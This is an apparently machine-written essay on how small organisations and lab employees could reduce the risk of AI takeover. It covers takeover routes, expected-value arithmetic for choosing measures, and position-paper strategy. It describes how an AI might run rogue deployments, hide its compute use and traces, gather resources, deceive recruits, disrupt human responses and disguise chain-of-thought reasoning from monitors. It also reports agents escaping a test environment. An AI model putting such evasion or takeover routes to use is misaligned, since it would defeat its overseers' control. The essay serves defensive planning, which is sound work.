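# How small organisations and AI lab employees can help prevent an AI takeover

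## What an AI takeover would involve and where small actors can intervene

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with aims their makers did not intend gain lasting control over human affairs. A system that breaks a rule for an afternoon and then loses its access has not taken over, because it has no lasting control. A takeover could end in human extinction, but it does not have to kill anyone. The distinction matters because many of the probabilities that researchers quote are for extinction alone.

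The usual explanation of how a takeover could happen starts with misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. This gap could arise in ordinary training. Developers train AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argues that this training could lead agents to undermine human control, seek resources and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with the score. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026, thinks recent incidents have made the worry more than theoretical.

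An AI takeover would require more than misalignment. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets out further conditions, including that the system has certain capacities of an agent and that some of its motivations concern outcomes in the world. Power helps bring about almost any outcome, so a system with such motivations has a reason to seek power. This argument is called instrumental convergence. A system indifferent to outcomes lacks this reason, although some accounts suppose that an AI might come to value power for its own sake.

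An AI takeover would probably begin at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These labs have the strongest systems first, along with a great deal of compute, the processors and processor time needed to train and run AI models. A lab takeover happens when an AI system escapes effective human oversight within the company that built it. Executives and staff might carry on working as usual while the system does large amounts of work that nobody can effectively check. One form of lab takeover is a rogue deployment, in which copies of an AI system run without authorisation. An internal rogue deployment runs on the lab's own computers, and an external one runs elsewhere, for instance on rented processors.

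Nothing on the scale of an AI takeover has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI firm, Hugging Face, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026). This was a serious failure of containment, but far from lasting control of anything. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Scribner adds that a system would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what it does and resisting shutdown.

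### Four routes, and what remains to be done after the lab

Writers repeatedly describe four routes by which an AI takeover could happen. In each, something goes wrong inside the lab, but the AI system would still have to do a lot in the outside world to take over.

In one route to an AI takeover, people hand over power willingly. Armies, companies and research institutes adopt AI because it works well, and perhaps also because AI systems argue persuasively for their own adoption. Eventually the people nominally in charge no longer understand what the systems are doing. At first, AI would probably be more useful to an army for analysing satellite images, planning operations and coordinating drones than for inventing weapons, but an army that relied on AI for those jobs would find it hard to act against it. Factories could make parts whose purpose no human understands, and a laboratory that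 runs experiments on an AI system's instructions could run a few that serve some other purpose. Within the AI developer, the system plans without effective monitoring and takes actions that its developers would reject if they understood them, all without needing to escape. To take over, however, it then needs institutions to keep granting it authority, and it must be able to stop them from taking that authority back.

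The covert route requires the system to do much more. It starts a rogue deployment inside the lab and also gets copies of itself out. Those copies need money and compute, and they have to avoid discovery long enough to develop weapons, possibly biological ones. Much of that work is physical, so the system has to recruit people and hide from them what they are helping to make. It also has to keep the human response disorganised, by spreading false information, launching cyberattacks or provoking a war between the United States and China.

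A new offensive technology would shorten that list. An AI system doing scientific research could discover a technology against which people have no defence; the usual example is microscopic machines called nanobots. It could do the research because people asked it to and gave it the resources, or it could do it in a rogue deployment, inside the lab or elsewhere. The only remaining steps would be to build the technology and use it. How likely this is depends largely on whether such a technology is easy to develop, which nobody knows.

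The last route is political. Voters might elect an AI system or a candidate it controls, or a president might come to defer to it on every decision, which would have the same effect. Inside the lab, staff need only fail to notice what the system is doing, or accept its explanation. Nearly all the work comes later. The system needs access to the public or to the leader, and controlling one government would not give it control of the world. It would have to do the same in other countries or use one country's strength to subdue the rest, which is more plausible if that country already has a decisive military advantage.

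People have a chance to obstruct any work an AI still has to do after taking over a lab. An internal rogue deployment has to hide both the processor time it uses and the traces of what it did. Compute accounting makes this harder by checking all of a lab's processor time against the jobs authorised to use it. So do tamper-evident logs, which let auditors detect later changes or deletions. An external deployment has to get processors from someone, so it would have more difficulty if the companies that rent them out checked who their customers were. Continued training is also an obstacle because it may change a system's aims. This gives the system a reason either to act early, perhaps before it is ready, or to pass its aims secretly to its successor.

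None of this helps much against a new offensive technology unless someone catches the research while it is still under way. And if the AI turns out to be well aligned, some measures, such as keeping it out of military planning or sealing off the research it does, would give up real benefits for nothing.

### The arithmetic

The division between the lab and the world outside gives a simple formula:

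P(takeover) = P(lab takeover) × P(takeover given lab takeover) + P(takeover by a route that needs no lab takeover)

Suppose the chance of a lab takeover is 10%, half of all lab takeovers would lead to a takeover of the world, and routes without a lab takeover add 1%. The total chance of a world takeover is then 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.06, or 6%. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates, and are meant to show how halving one of them would affect the total.

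| Change to the illustrative numbers | P(takeover) |
|---|---|
| No change | 6% |
| Lab takeover falls from 10% to 5% | 3.5% |
| Takeover given lab takeover falls from 50% to 25% | 3.5% |
| Routes without a lab takeover fall from 1% to 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Both lab takeover and takeover given lab takeover fall by half | 2.25% |

Halving either factor in the product does the same good, whatever the starting numbers, so the better choice is whichever is easier to halve. That may well depend on how many people are already working on each. Each effort also does less good once the other has succeeded. Halving the chance of a lab takeover removes 2.5 percentage points if nobody has reduced the conditional probability, but only 1.25 points if somebody has already halved it. People who think a lab takeover is likely should therefore care more about what happens after one. If the chance of a lab takeover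 were 40%, halving the conditional probability would remove 10 points.

Small changes still matter in this calculation. Moving the conditional probability from 50% to 49% lowers the total by 0.1 percentage points. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by that much saves over eight million lives in expectation. A takeover might not cause extinction, so his estimate only partly applies. A group that achieved a one-point change would also never find out, because nobody could measure a change that small in a probability like this.

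The formula is crude in other ways. The conditional probability averages over very different cases, from a barely capable system that somebody catches within days to one far beyond human ability, and most of the measures above would do more against the weaker system. The terms can also move together. A monitoring scheme that makes a lab safer might reassure governments enough that they hand AI more power than they otherwise would, so part of the gain would be lost through the last term. That term is also hard to define. If people hand power to a system whose plans nobody inside the company could follow, that could count as a lab takeover or fall under the last term. The choice matters little as long as each case is counted once.

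### How people in and around the labs rate the risk

The published figures are all overall probabilities, and they cover different events over different periods. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was referring to future models; he called the risk from existing ones "low", according to GDN Online. In a video described by The Jerusalem Post, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that number "ridiculously high". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a broader outcome than extinction.

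In his September statement, Christiano estimated the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. In November, speaking as a private citizen, he told an interviewer that the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two statements are fairly close, since 4% is nearer to 10% than to 1% on a logarithmic scale. He sounded more worried in a lecture that month, when he said that the odds of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). On Christiano's view, the difference between 10% and a coin flip depends largely on how developers behave, which leaves room for other people to influence the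 result.

Some put the danger much higher. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), and Scribner lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. By contrast, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust, according to Scribner. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea of extinction by 2030 outright. He accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but argues that constant attention to what he calls fantasies has made matters worse. Company leaders also differ. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) contrasts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who signed a public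 statement on extinction risk, with Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company, who said "the biggest risk could be missing out". It also notes that Meta's leaders rarely address extreme risks.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who produces such a number is "just making a wild guess". Critics suspect the companies of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. Axios' reporters, who had spoken with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, found them increasingly frightened in private, which suggests the warnings are not purely marketing. But employees who publicly give a figure have chosen to speak, and may well be more worried than their colleagues. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger's number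 was a personal estimate, and that many serious researchers would put it far lower. The figures show that several well-informed people with access to unreleased models do not regard the risk as negligible, but not how large the risk is.

### Three kinds of contribution

For anyone who takes the risk seriously, how to help with a given measure depends on what is holding it up. Sometimes everyone concerned knows how to carry it out, but nobody has decided to. Identity checks on the customers of processor-rental companies are a fair example, since banks have long done something similar. In such cases, it helps to popularise the measure by talking about it with acquaintances in labs and government, or by publishing a position paper (a short public document that argues for one measure or policy and names who should adopt it).

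People who have the authority can implement the measure themselves instead of persuading others to do it. An engineer in charge of a lab's logging system may be able to change how it stores records without asking anyone outside the team. Such decisions matter a good deal because labs face little outside compulsion. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reported that in September 2026 the United States had a voluntary scheme giving the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models, but no mandatory national framework.

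Other measures still need research. For example, a remote off-switch for a data centre must receive shutdown commands without giving intruders a way to steal the model. Until someone has worked out how to engineer this, a campaign for off-switches can win little more than promises. Continuing to study a measure that is ready for use is the opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make and may be more tempting to researchers.

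The small actors are individual lab employees, research groups of a few people, and small companies. Lab employees can see the systems, know which proposals would work in practice, and can sometimes make the changes themselves. But they lack independence and, very often, influence over the lab's larger direction. In the videos that The Jerusalem Post describes, current and former staff said that labs celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, found the company becoming more siloed and harder to steer.

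By contrast, an outside group can publish what it likes and has no product to defend, but it sees only what the labs choose to show. Readers of Christiano's statement debated this trade-off between access and independence in the comments. One thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to join powerful institutions while others stay fully independent; another found it crazy that people have to choose.

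Small organisations can also move fast. Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety just after receiving a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026, and by early September he was setting up an institute for mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety. Gowers, who sits on the institute's advisory panel, reports that Tsimerman readily admits an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more. A small company can move just as fast and can give people a working product, which a research group seldom does. But it needs customers, and few people will pay to prevent a disaster they do not expect.

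Work at this scale is worthwhile because small successes can spread. Karnofsky, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), favours measures that help a little even if they only partly succeed, and that help even if other efforts fail. He thinks a few more very good security specialists could make a large difference. He also argues that companies find it much easier to copy a practice that works elsewhere than to invent one, and that governments writing regulations prefer to adopt existing frameworks and hire the people who built them. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and holds equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is more relevant to his views about working for labs than to this argument.

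Karnofsky also records the objection that people worried about takeover don't need to do this job themselves, because the labs can hire ordinary security professionals. The objection is about counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contribution. Karnofsky disagrees with it, but it has some force wherever a rich company already wants the work done. It has much less force where the work brings the company no commercial benefit or the finding would embarrass it.

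## Choosing a measure to work on

A small group can work on one or two of the dozens of possible measures against an AI takeover. A sensible way to choose is to ask six questions about each candidate, starting with those that are quick to answer and might rule it out. This section's example is Westover's suggestion, in an undated draft, that AI systems from other labs should periodically reread the old logs of a lab's own AI, looking for signs of a rogue deployment.

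### Six questions about a measure

One way to judge a measure is by which step in a takeover it blocks. For example, rereading old logs makes it harder for an AI to keep an internal rogue deployment hidden, because the AI was less capable when it left traces in them. The method also relies on systems from different labs not colluding, and Westover thinks it highly likely that they won't if one of them is aligned. Naming the step exposes proposals that only sound relevant, such as "better AI governance", which blocks nothing until somebody specifies what an AI could no longer do. It also matters what the AI would do instead, since blocking one route achieves little if another is just as easy.

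Next, is the measure ready to use, or does it need research? *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* describes how a security measure typically comes into use. A policy research organisation such as RAND names an objective, for instance preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and proposes some strategies. A technical organisation turns these into something usable, and then somebody adopts it. A measure can stall at any of these steps. AI systems can already read the old logs, so the main unsolved problem there is how to share the logs safely.

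Some research is too big for a small group. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts rate areas of technical research for importance and for tractability, meaning whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The experts rated eight areas as important but not tractable on that budget, all involving either applied security engineering, such as controlling access to models, or a deep understanding of how models work. A group of three people with far less than $10 million should probably avoid these areas unless it can join a larger project.

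Overseeing and monitoring AI agents, which would include rereading their logs, scored 4.67 out of 5 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Nine experts rated that area, but only three or four rated the top-ranked one, so the exact ranking means little. The survey also closed in March 2025 and counted any harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion as severe, a threshold far below a takeover. Still, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, which the security company Irregular produced with RAND in 2026, reached a compatible result. It found that the most cost-effective work is on shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response, while the most important work tends to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. A small group may therefore do more good with a modest project than with the most important one.

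The third question is who can adopt the measure, and the answer should be a person or an office, not "the industry". Many proposals never reach anyone who could adopt them. Dickens' *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* (2025) gives a quick estimate that funding for getting safety proposals implemented is less than 10% of funding for research. For the old logs, two labs would have to agree, so no single employee could adopt the measure.

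Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) recommends planning for a company where ten people are really worried about misalignment and the rest pay lip service to the risk. Those ten might get a measure through if it puts little burden on the company, but probably not if it delays a product. Having one lab's model reread another lab's logs would take some processor time and, more seriously, show trade secrets to a competitor. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), by an employee of the outside evaluator METR, describes a similar problem. Full transparency would wipe out much of the companies' valuable intellectual property and some of America's lead over China, so METR is working on a more limited scheme that relies on outside auditors. The log proposal might work the same way, with an outside evaluator running one lab's model on the other's logs so that neither lab sees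 the other's secrets.

It also helps to find out who already works on the measure. Dickens lists the organisations involved in each of his project ideas. He names seven that talk to policymakers about extinction risk, but some have at most one full-time person doing it. Such lists go out of date quickly, so it makes sense to contact the groups on them. A newcomer to a crowded field adds less than its average member does. As a commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) points out, 500 researchers would have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000 would. But a field may be empty because other people looked at the measure and found that it doesn't work.

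Finally, the choice depends on how much harm the measure could do, especially if the AI is not misaligned. One of Westover's proposals is a data centre that goes offline or destroys itself unless a particular person enters a password every week. If the AI were harmless and that person fell ill, the owner could lose the data centre needlessly. Rereading logs is much safer, since the worst likely result is some wasted processor time.

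A measure can also do harm by giving one company or government more power. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from centralised power above 10%, even assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. An expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* called centralised power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. An off-switch for data centres would add to this risk, because whoever controls it would have power over every company that uses the data centres. Requiring two independent bodies to agree would reduce that power but also slow down a shutdown in an emergency.

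### Two published lists

Westover's draft and Benjamin Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* (July 2026) both recommend measures, but the authors chose them in different ways. Westover assumes that an AI has already taken over a lab and asks what a small organisation or a lab employee could still do to stop it from taking over the world. Out of a long list, Westover picks three items as the most promising:

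- detecting rogue deployments, with hardware that stores an AI's actions reliably and with people and AIs from several labs searching the records;
- planning what to do after catching one, including ways to shut it down, identity checks at companies that rent out processors, and an AI version of the Moscow–Washington hotline;
- biological defences.

Todd starts from disagreement. Some people want an indefinite international pause and others want the United States to win a race against China, so he looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, on many different views. From these he picks the ones that are most neglected relative to their potential benefit, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He is concerned with concentration of power and engineered pandemics as well as loss of control. His eleven priorities are:

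1. speeding up research on alignment and control;
2. testing by third parties and tracking of compute;
3. red lines and emergency plans, including an off-switch;
4. preparing for an international slowdown;
5. a balance of power between companies and countries;
6. protecting frontier models from theft;
7. defences against pandemics;
8. preparing for later problems, such as how to treat digital minds;
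9. preparing to use AI itself for all this work;
10. informing the public and training more people;
11. improving the list.

All three of Westover's items have close counterparts on Todd's list: tracking and testing, emergency plans, and pandemic defences. This overlap is mildly encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Todd looked for agreement among the people he most respects and Westover says that most of the draft's ideas are not original.

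Todd and Westover also both want compute tracked, but for different reasons. Todd wants to prevent a company from secretly beginning an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Westover wants a lab to account for its compute so that an AI can't use it secretly. One set of records could serve both purposes, which makes compute tracking attractive to people who disagree about whether the company or the AI is the greater danger. Todd also proposes agreeing in advance on what should trigger an emergency plan, a step missing from Westover's plans. He thinks that without such agreement, people get used to capabilities that would have alarmed them two years earlier.

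Westover's three items leave out alignment research, theft of models, any slowdown and the danger of one company gaining control. Much of this is because the analysis starts after a lab takeover. More surprisingly, the three items do little against an AI that gains power by persuasion or because people hand it power. The longer list does cover this, for instance with a rule that nobody should talk to a highly persuasive AI alone. Westover also acknowledges that the person who suggested the draft's central question thinks its claims about computer security are wrong. Detection and shutdown both depend on computer security, so anyone who works on those items should consult a specialist first.

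Todd's list is much broader but gives a small group less help in choosing. He doesn't rank the priorities by who could carry them out or say what each would require of the adopter, and several are far too large for a few people. He also doesn't mention preserving an AI's logs or searching old ones, which a lab employee could start on. The slowdown may fail his own test, since somebody who wants to win the race against China would be unlikely to call it harmless. Todd partly avoids this problem by recommending only that people work out now how a slowdown would operate. He also writes that anyone confident their work is helpful is wrong.

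### A comparison with numbers

If two measures survive the six questions, a rough calculation can help to choose between them. For measures that work after a lab takeover, the expected gain is:

gain = P(lab takeover) × cut in P(takeover given lab takeover) × P(the work brings about that cut)

Suppose the chance of a lab takeover is again 10%. A researcher could write a position paper for a shutdown plan that would cut the later risk from 50% to 45%, and the paper has a 5% chance of getting a lab to adopt it. The expected gain is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or 0.025 percentage points. A lab employee could install a tamper-evident log that cuts the later risk only from 50% to 49% but has a 60% chance of staying in place. The expected gain is 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points. The log's expected gain is 2.4 times as large, although the plan would do five times as much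 good if a lab adopted it.

All these numbers are illustrative, and changing just one can reverse the order:

| Changed guess | Paper (points) | Log (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| The paper has a 15% chance of causing adoption | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| The plan cuts the later risk to 35% | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| The log has a 20% chance of staying in place | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| The lab had a two in three chance of installing the log anyway | 0.025 | 0.02 |
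| The chance of a lab takeover is 40% | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The fiercely disputed chance of a lab takeover doesn't affect which measure ranks higher, because it multiplies both gains. The ranking does depend on effort, since the log gains more per month of work only if it takes less than 2.4 times as long as the paper. The formula also leaves out some benefits. If the log lowered the chance of a lab takeover from 10% to 9.9%, perhaps by exposing trouble earlier, that would add about 0.03 points.

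The gains themselves look too high. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) measures work in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. In its three simple models, one additional career averts 10, 49 or 286 microdooms. If every takeover counted as an existential catastrophe, the log would avert 600, about twice the highest of those estimates. The models may be too pessimistic, but more likely a single log would cut the later risk by less than a percentage point.

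Other estimates of this kind vary enormously. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) estimates 830 years of life saved per researcher on low assumptions and 5 million on median ones. Much of the difference comes from guesses about whether the research works. The low case uses a 1% chance of a 1% reduction in risk, and the median case uses a 50% chance of a 5% reduction.

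Errors can also go unnoticed. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a first-year university student estimated that a safety researcher's work was equivalent to donating about $5 million a year to effective global health charities. A forecaster then pointed out that the student had attributed a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe to a forecasting group whose actual estimate was 25%. Correcting this would raise the value, but commenters also worried that some safety research has sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. If so, the value could even be negative.

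A calculation like this can reasonably rule out an option that looks a hundred times worse than another, but it can't settle a choice between options that differ by a factor of 2.4. It is more useful for showing which guess to check next, and some are fairly easy to check. The employee could ask how many earlier changes to the logging system were still in place a year later, and the researcher could ask the people who would have to approve the shutdown plan what would stop them from approving it.

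### Whether small measures distract from a halt or a treaty

Gabriel Alfour would object to this way of choosing. He started the lobbying programme at ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) argues that model testing, research into how models work and cautious policy work keep giving worried people a respectable alternative to telling lawmakers and the public about the risk of extinction. Each alternative is defensible, but he thinks that together they have diverted money, talent and attention for a decade. Funders often asked him why they shouldn't support one of these less awkward projects, and he answered that the projects don't work.

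A halt or a treaty could achieve far more than a log. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence and verifying that countries comply. They believe this would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates how the risk of an AI takeover varies with political will, from 7% with strong international cooperation to 75% with almost no dedicated effort.

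But anyone deciding how to spend the next year also has to consider how likely they are to bring a treaty about. With the illustrative numbers used here, the risk of a takeover that begins with a lab takeover is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. A treaty that removed all of this risk would lower the chance of a takeover by 5 percentage points. To match the log, a campaigner would need a 1.2% chance of causing the treaty, which few small groups could honestly claim. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist, and Greenblatt recommends focusing most effort on futures in which a leading company, or just a small team inside one, does what it can.

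Small measures can also help make a treaty possible. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its plan involves a deal that lets the United States and China check each other's data centres, and *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) lists verification as a problem that still needs work. A lab that had already learned to account for its compute would be much easier to inspect. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Greenblatt argues that verification and very strong transparency would go "pretty far" even without the rest of the plan.

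Technical work also gives campaigners evidence. One reader of Alfour's essay looked up five of the British MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement and found only one speech about superintelligence. Much of that speech was about experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models. Alfour regards this kind of work as a distraction.

A weak measure might make a strong one less likely, by reassuring people or using up their patience with regulation. Dickens looked briefly at historical examples and got the impression that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not. His evidence is thin, but it gives some reason to doubt that weak measures usually hinder stronger ones.

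Alfour's objection is strongest when the same money or person could do either job. A policy specialist who privately fears extinction but talks to officials only about lesser harms may well be making the mistake Alfour describes. The objection is much weaker for an engineer who could fix a lab's logs in a month but would make a poor lobbyist.

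## Writing a position paper and following it into practice

Three people who want frontier labs to adopt compute accounting could write a position paper arguing for it in a few weeks. Getting a lab to act on the paper would take much longer, and most of what can go wrong happens after publication.

### The steps

The paper should make one claim, in this case that a lab can't rule out an internal rogue deployment unless it can account for its processor time. A second claim, say about export controls, gives readers another reason to disagree and lets a lab act on only the easier one.

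The paper should also name whoever has to act, which might be the person who runs each lab's computing cluster and, at the end of 2026, the labs' new auditors. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies had signed voluntary commitments on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A paper on compute accounting would be far more useful to the people drafting those standards before they finish than a month afterwards.

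The group then states its request, and outsiders should be able to check whether a lab has met it. The group could ask each lab to work out every month what percentage of its processor time it could not match to authorised jobs, and to publish that figure. An auditor would need to confirm it, because a lab has an obvious reason to report a small number.

Co-authors from the labs improve the request because they know what would go wrong with it. An engineer might point out that thousands of short test jobs never enter the records, so the first published figure would look alarming for no good reason. Once the paper is out, the same engineer can argue for it in meetings that outsiders never hear about. However, employers may want to approve the text, which would delay the paper, and the co-authors may face pressure to soften it.

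Circulating the draft privately before release serves a similar purpose for people who won't sign. The group should send it to everyone named in it and to a few likely opponents, and ask what would stop them from doing what the paper requests. A lab that agrees early may be willing to announce its decision on the day of publication. A lab may also suggest edits that would leave it nothing to comply with, so the group should decide beforehand which part of the request it won't give up.

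Follow-up is the step groups most easily neglect, although it needs little more than a list of names and a calendar. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, provides a good model. In December 2024 it wrote to companies that had signed two sets of voluntary AI commitments. It linked to what each company had already published, asked what the company had done under each numbered commitment, and said it would publish an assessment in February. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered the same day. Amazon answered twelve days after the deadline (Schrantz, 2025). The Center had given the wrong weekday for that deadline, so the chip designer Arm had to write back to ask which date it meant.

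### Precise and broad requests

A broad version of the request would be that labs should know what their computers are doing. Almost anyone at a lab could sign that, and almost any lab could say it already complied. Some of those people would not sign the precise version, with its monthly percentage. One lab might object that the figure reveals too much about its capacity, another that a month is too short.

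A precise target can also backfire. A lab could lower its unmatched percentage by authorising jobs in large, vaguely described batches, which would make the accounting worse. The authors therefore need to know the subject well before they choose a number. If they don't, a broad request is safer.

Whether to write a broad paper or propose a specific policy depends mostly on what is missing. A broad paper with many signatures can make an idea respectable when few people have heard of it, but another one adds very little when everybody already agrees and nothing happens. A third option is to request disclosure instead of a particular policy. For example, a lab could decide how to account for its compute but have to publish the method. This requires less of the lab, and outsiders can check it quite easily.

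### Four stages to check

An idea can have an effect at four stages, each of which needs its own evidence: people know about it, somebody promises to carry it out, somebody carries it out, and it works.

| Stage | What to find out about compute accounting | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Whether the people who run the clusters have heard of it | They bring it up without prompting |
| Promised | Whether a lab has undertaken to do it | A public statement with a date |
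| Implemented | Whether the lab does it every month | Published figures that an auditor has confirmed |
| Working | Whether it would expose a rogue deployment | A drill in which staff run an unauthorised job and see if the accounts reveal it |

Multiplying the chances of passing each stage shows where more effort would help. The illustrative shutdown paper in the previous section had a 5% chance of getting a lab to adopt its plan. That could break down into a 50% chance that the right people learn of the plan, a 25% chance that they then promise to adopt it, and a 40% chance that they keep the promise: 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.05. Raising the last figure to 80% would double the total, and so would making certain that all the right people knew of the plan. Sending the lab polite emails for a year to raise the last figure may well take less effort than publicising the plan that widely.

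Not all of the 5% chance is due to the paper, either. If the lab had a 3% chance of adopting such a plan without it, the paper adds 2 percentage points.

### Chain-of-thought monitorability

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that such monitoring was a valuable opportunity to improve safety, but that seemingly routine decisions about training and design could make it impossible.

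The paper had 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI (including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki) and five at Anthropic, so just over half came from the three labs that most needed to act. The rest included people from Meta, Amazon, METR and several small groups. The two lead authors worked outside the labs, Tomek Korbak at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Four other experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, endorsed the paper.

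*Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to work towards standard evaluations of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. Once credible evaluations existed, developers should publish the results in system cards, the documents that labs release with new models, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. This was a mild request, since it did not require any lab to promise that its models' reasoning would stay readable. The paper warned that firm commitments of that sort could get in the way of better safety methods. Its authors also signed as individuals, so no employer had agreed to anything. One commenter on the paper's forum post wrote that it created common knowledge of the danger but "doesn't commit anyone to anything".

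OpenAI did much of what the position paper recommended. In December 2025 it published evaluations of this kind in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. In January 2026 the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which recommended chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer of defence among several. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their own reasoning, since a model that can do this might also be able to disguise its reasoning. No frontier model succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI said it would report this measure alongside monitorability in future system cards, and repeated its commitment not to apply training pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models.

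Korbak had moved to OpenAI by then and co-wrote the March study with three others. He had asked for the practice and then helped carry it out, which is a direct link between the paper and OpenAI's work. But OpenAI may have done so without the paper, because Pachocki says it had worked to preserve this kind of monitoring since its first reasoning models, which came before the paper. OpenAI dismissed both Korbak and Balesni in October 2026, according to the Associated Press.

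In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak said that system cards from Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also begun to discuss monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited the three labs' disclosures for four indicators. No lab reported all four, but each indicator was reported by at least one lab. This suggests writing precise requests that ask only for things some competitor already does, so that nobody can call them impossible.

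The labs gave up fairly little to do all of this, but they may have to give up more to keep reasoning readable. Some newer designs let a model do part of its reasoning without writing it down. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies finding that these designs can match ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used such a design in its new model, Astra. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the design's use so that the reasoning stayed legible. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), the company acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but denied that this was intentional.

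People on both sides of the argument had signed the 2025 paper. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a small nonprofit, calling Astra's apparent ability to solve hard mathematics problems without written reasoning "extremely concerning". Pachocki wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

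The paper won very wide agreement, but it drew no red line, and its request was almost impossible to violate. As worded, it asked labs only to weigh the loss of monitorability and explain their decision in the system card.

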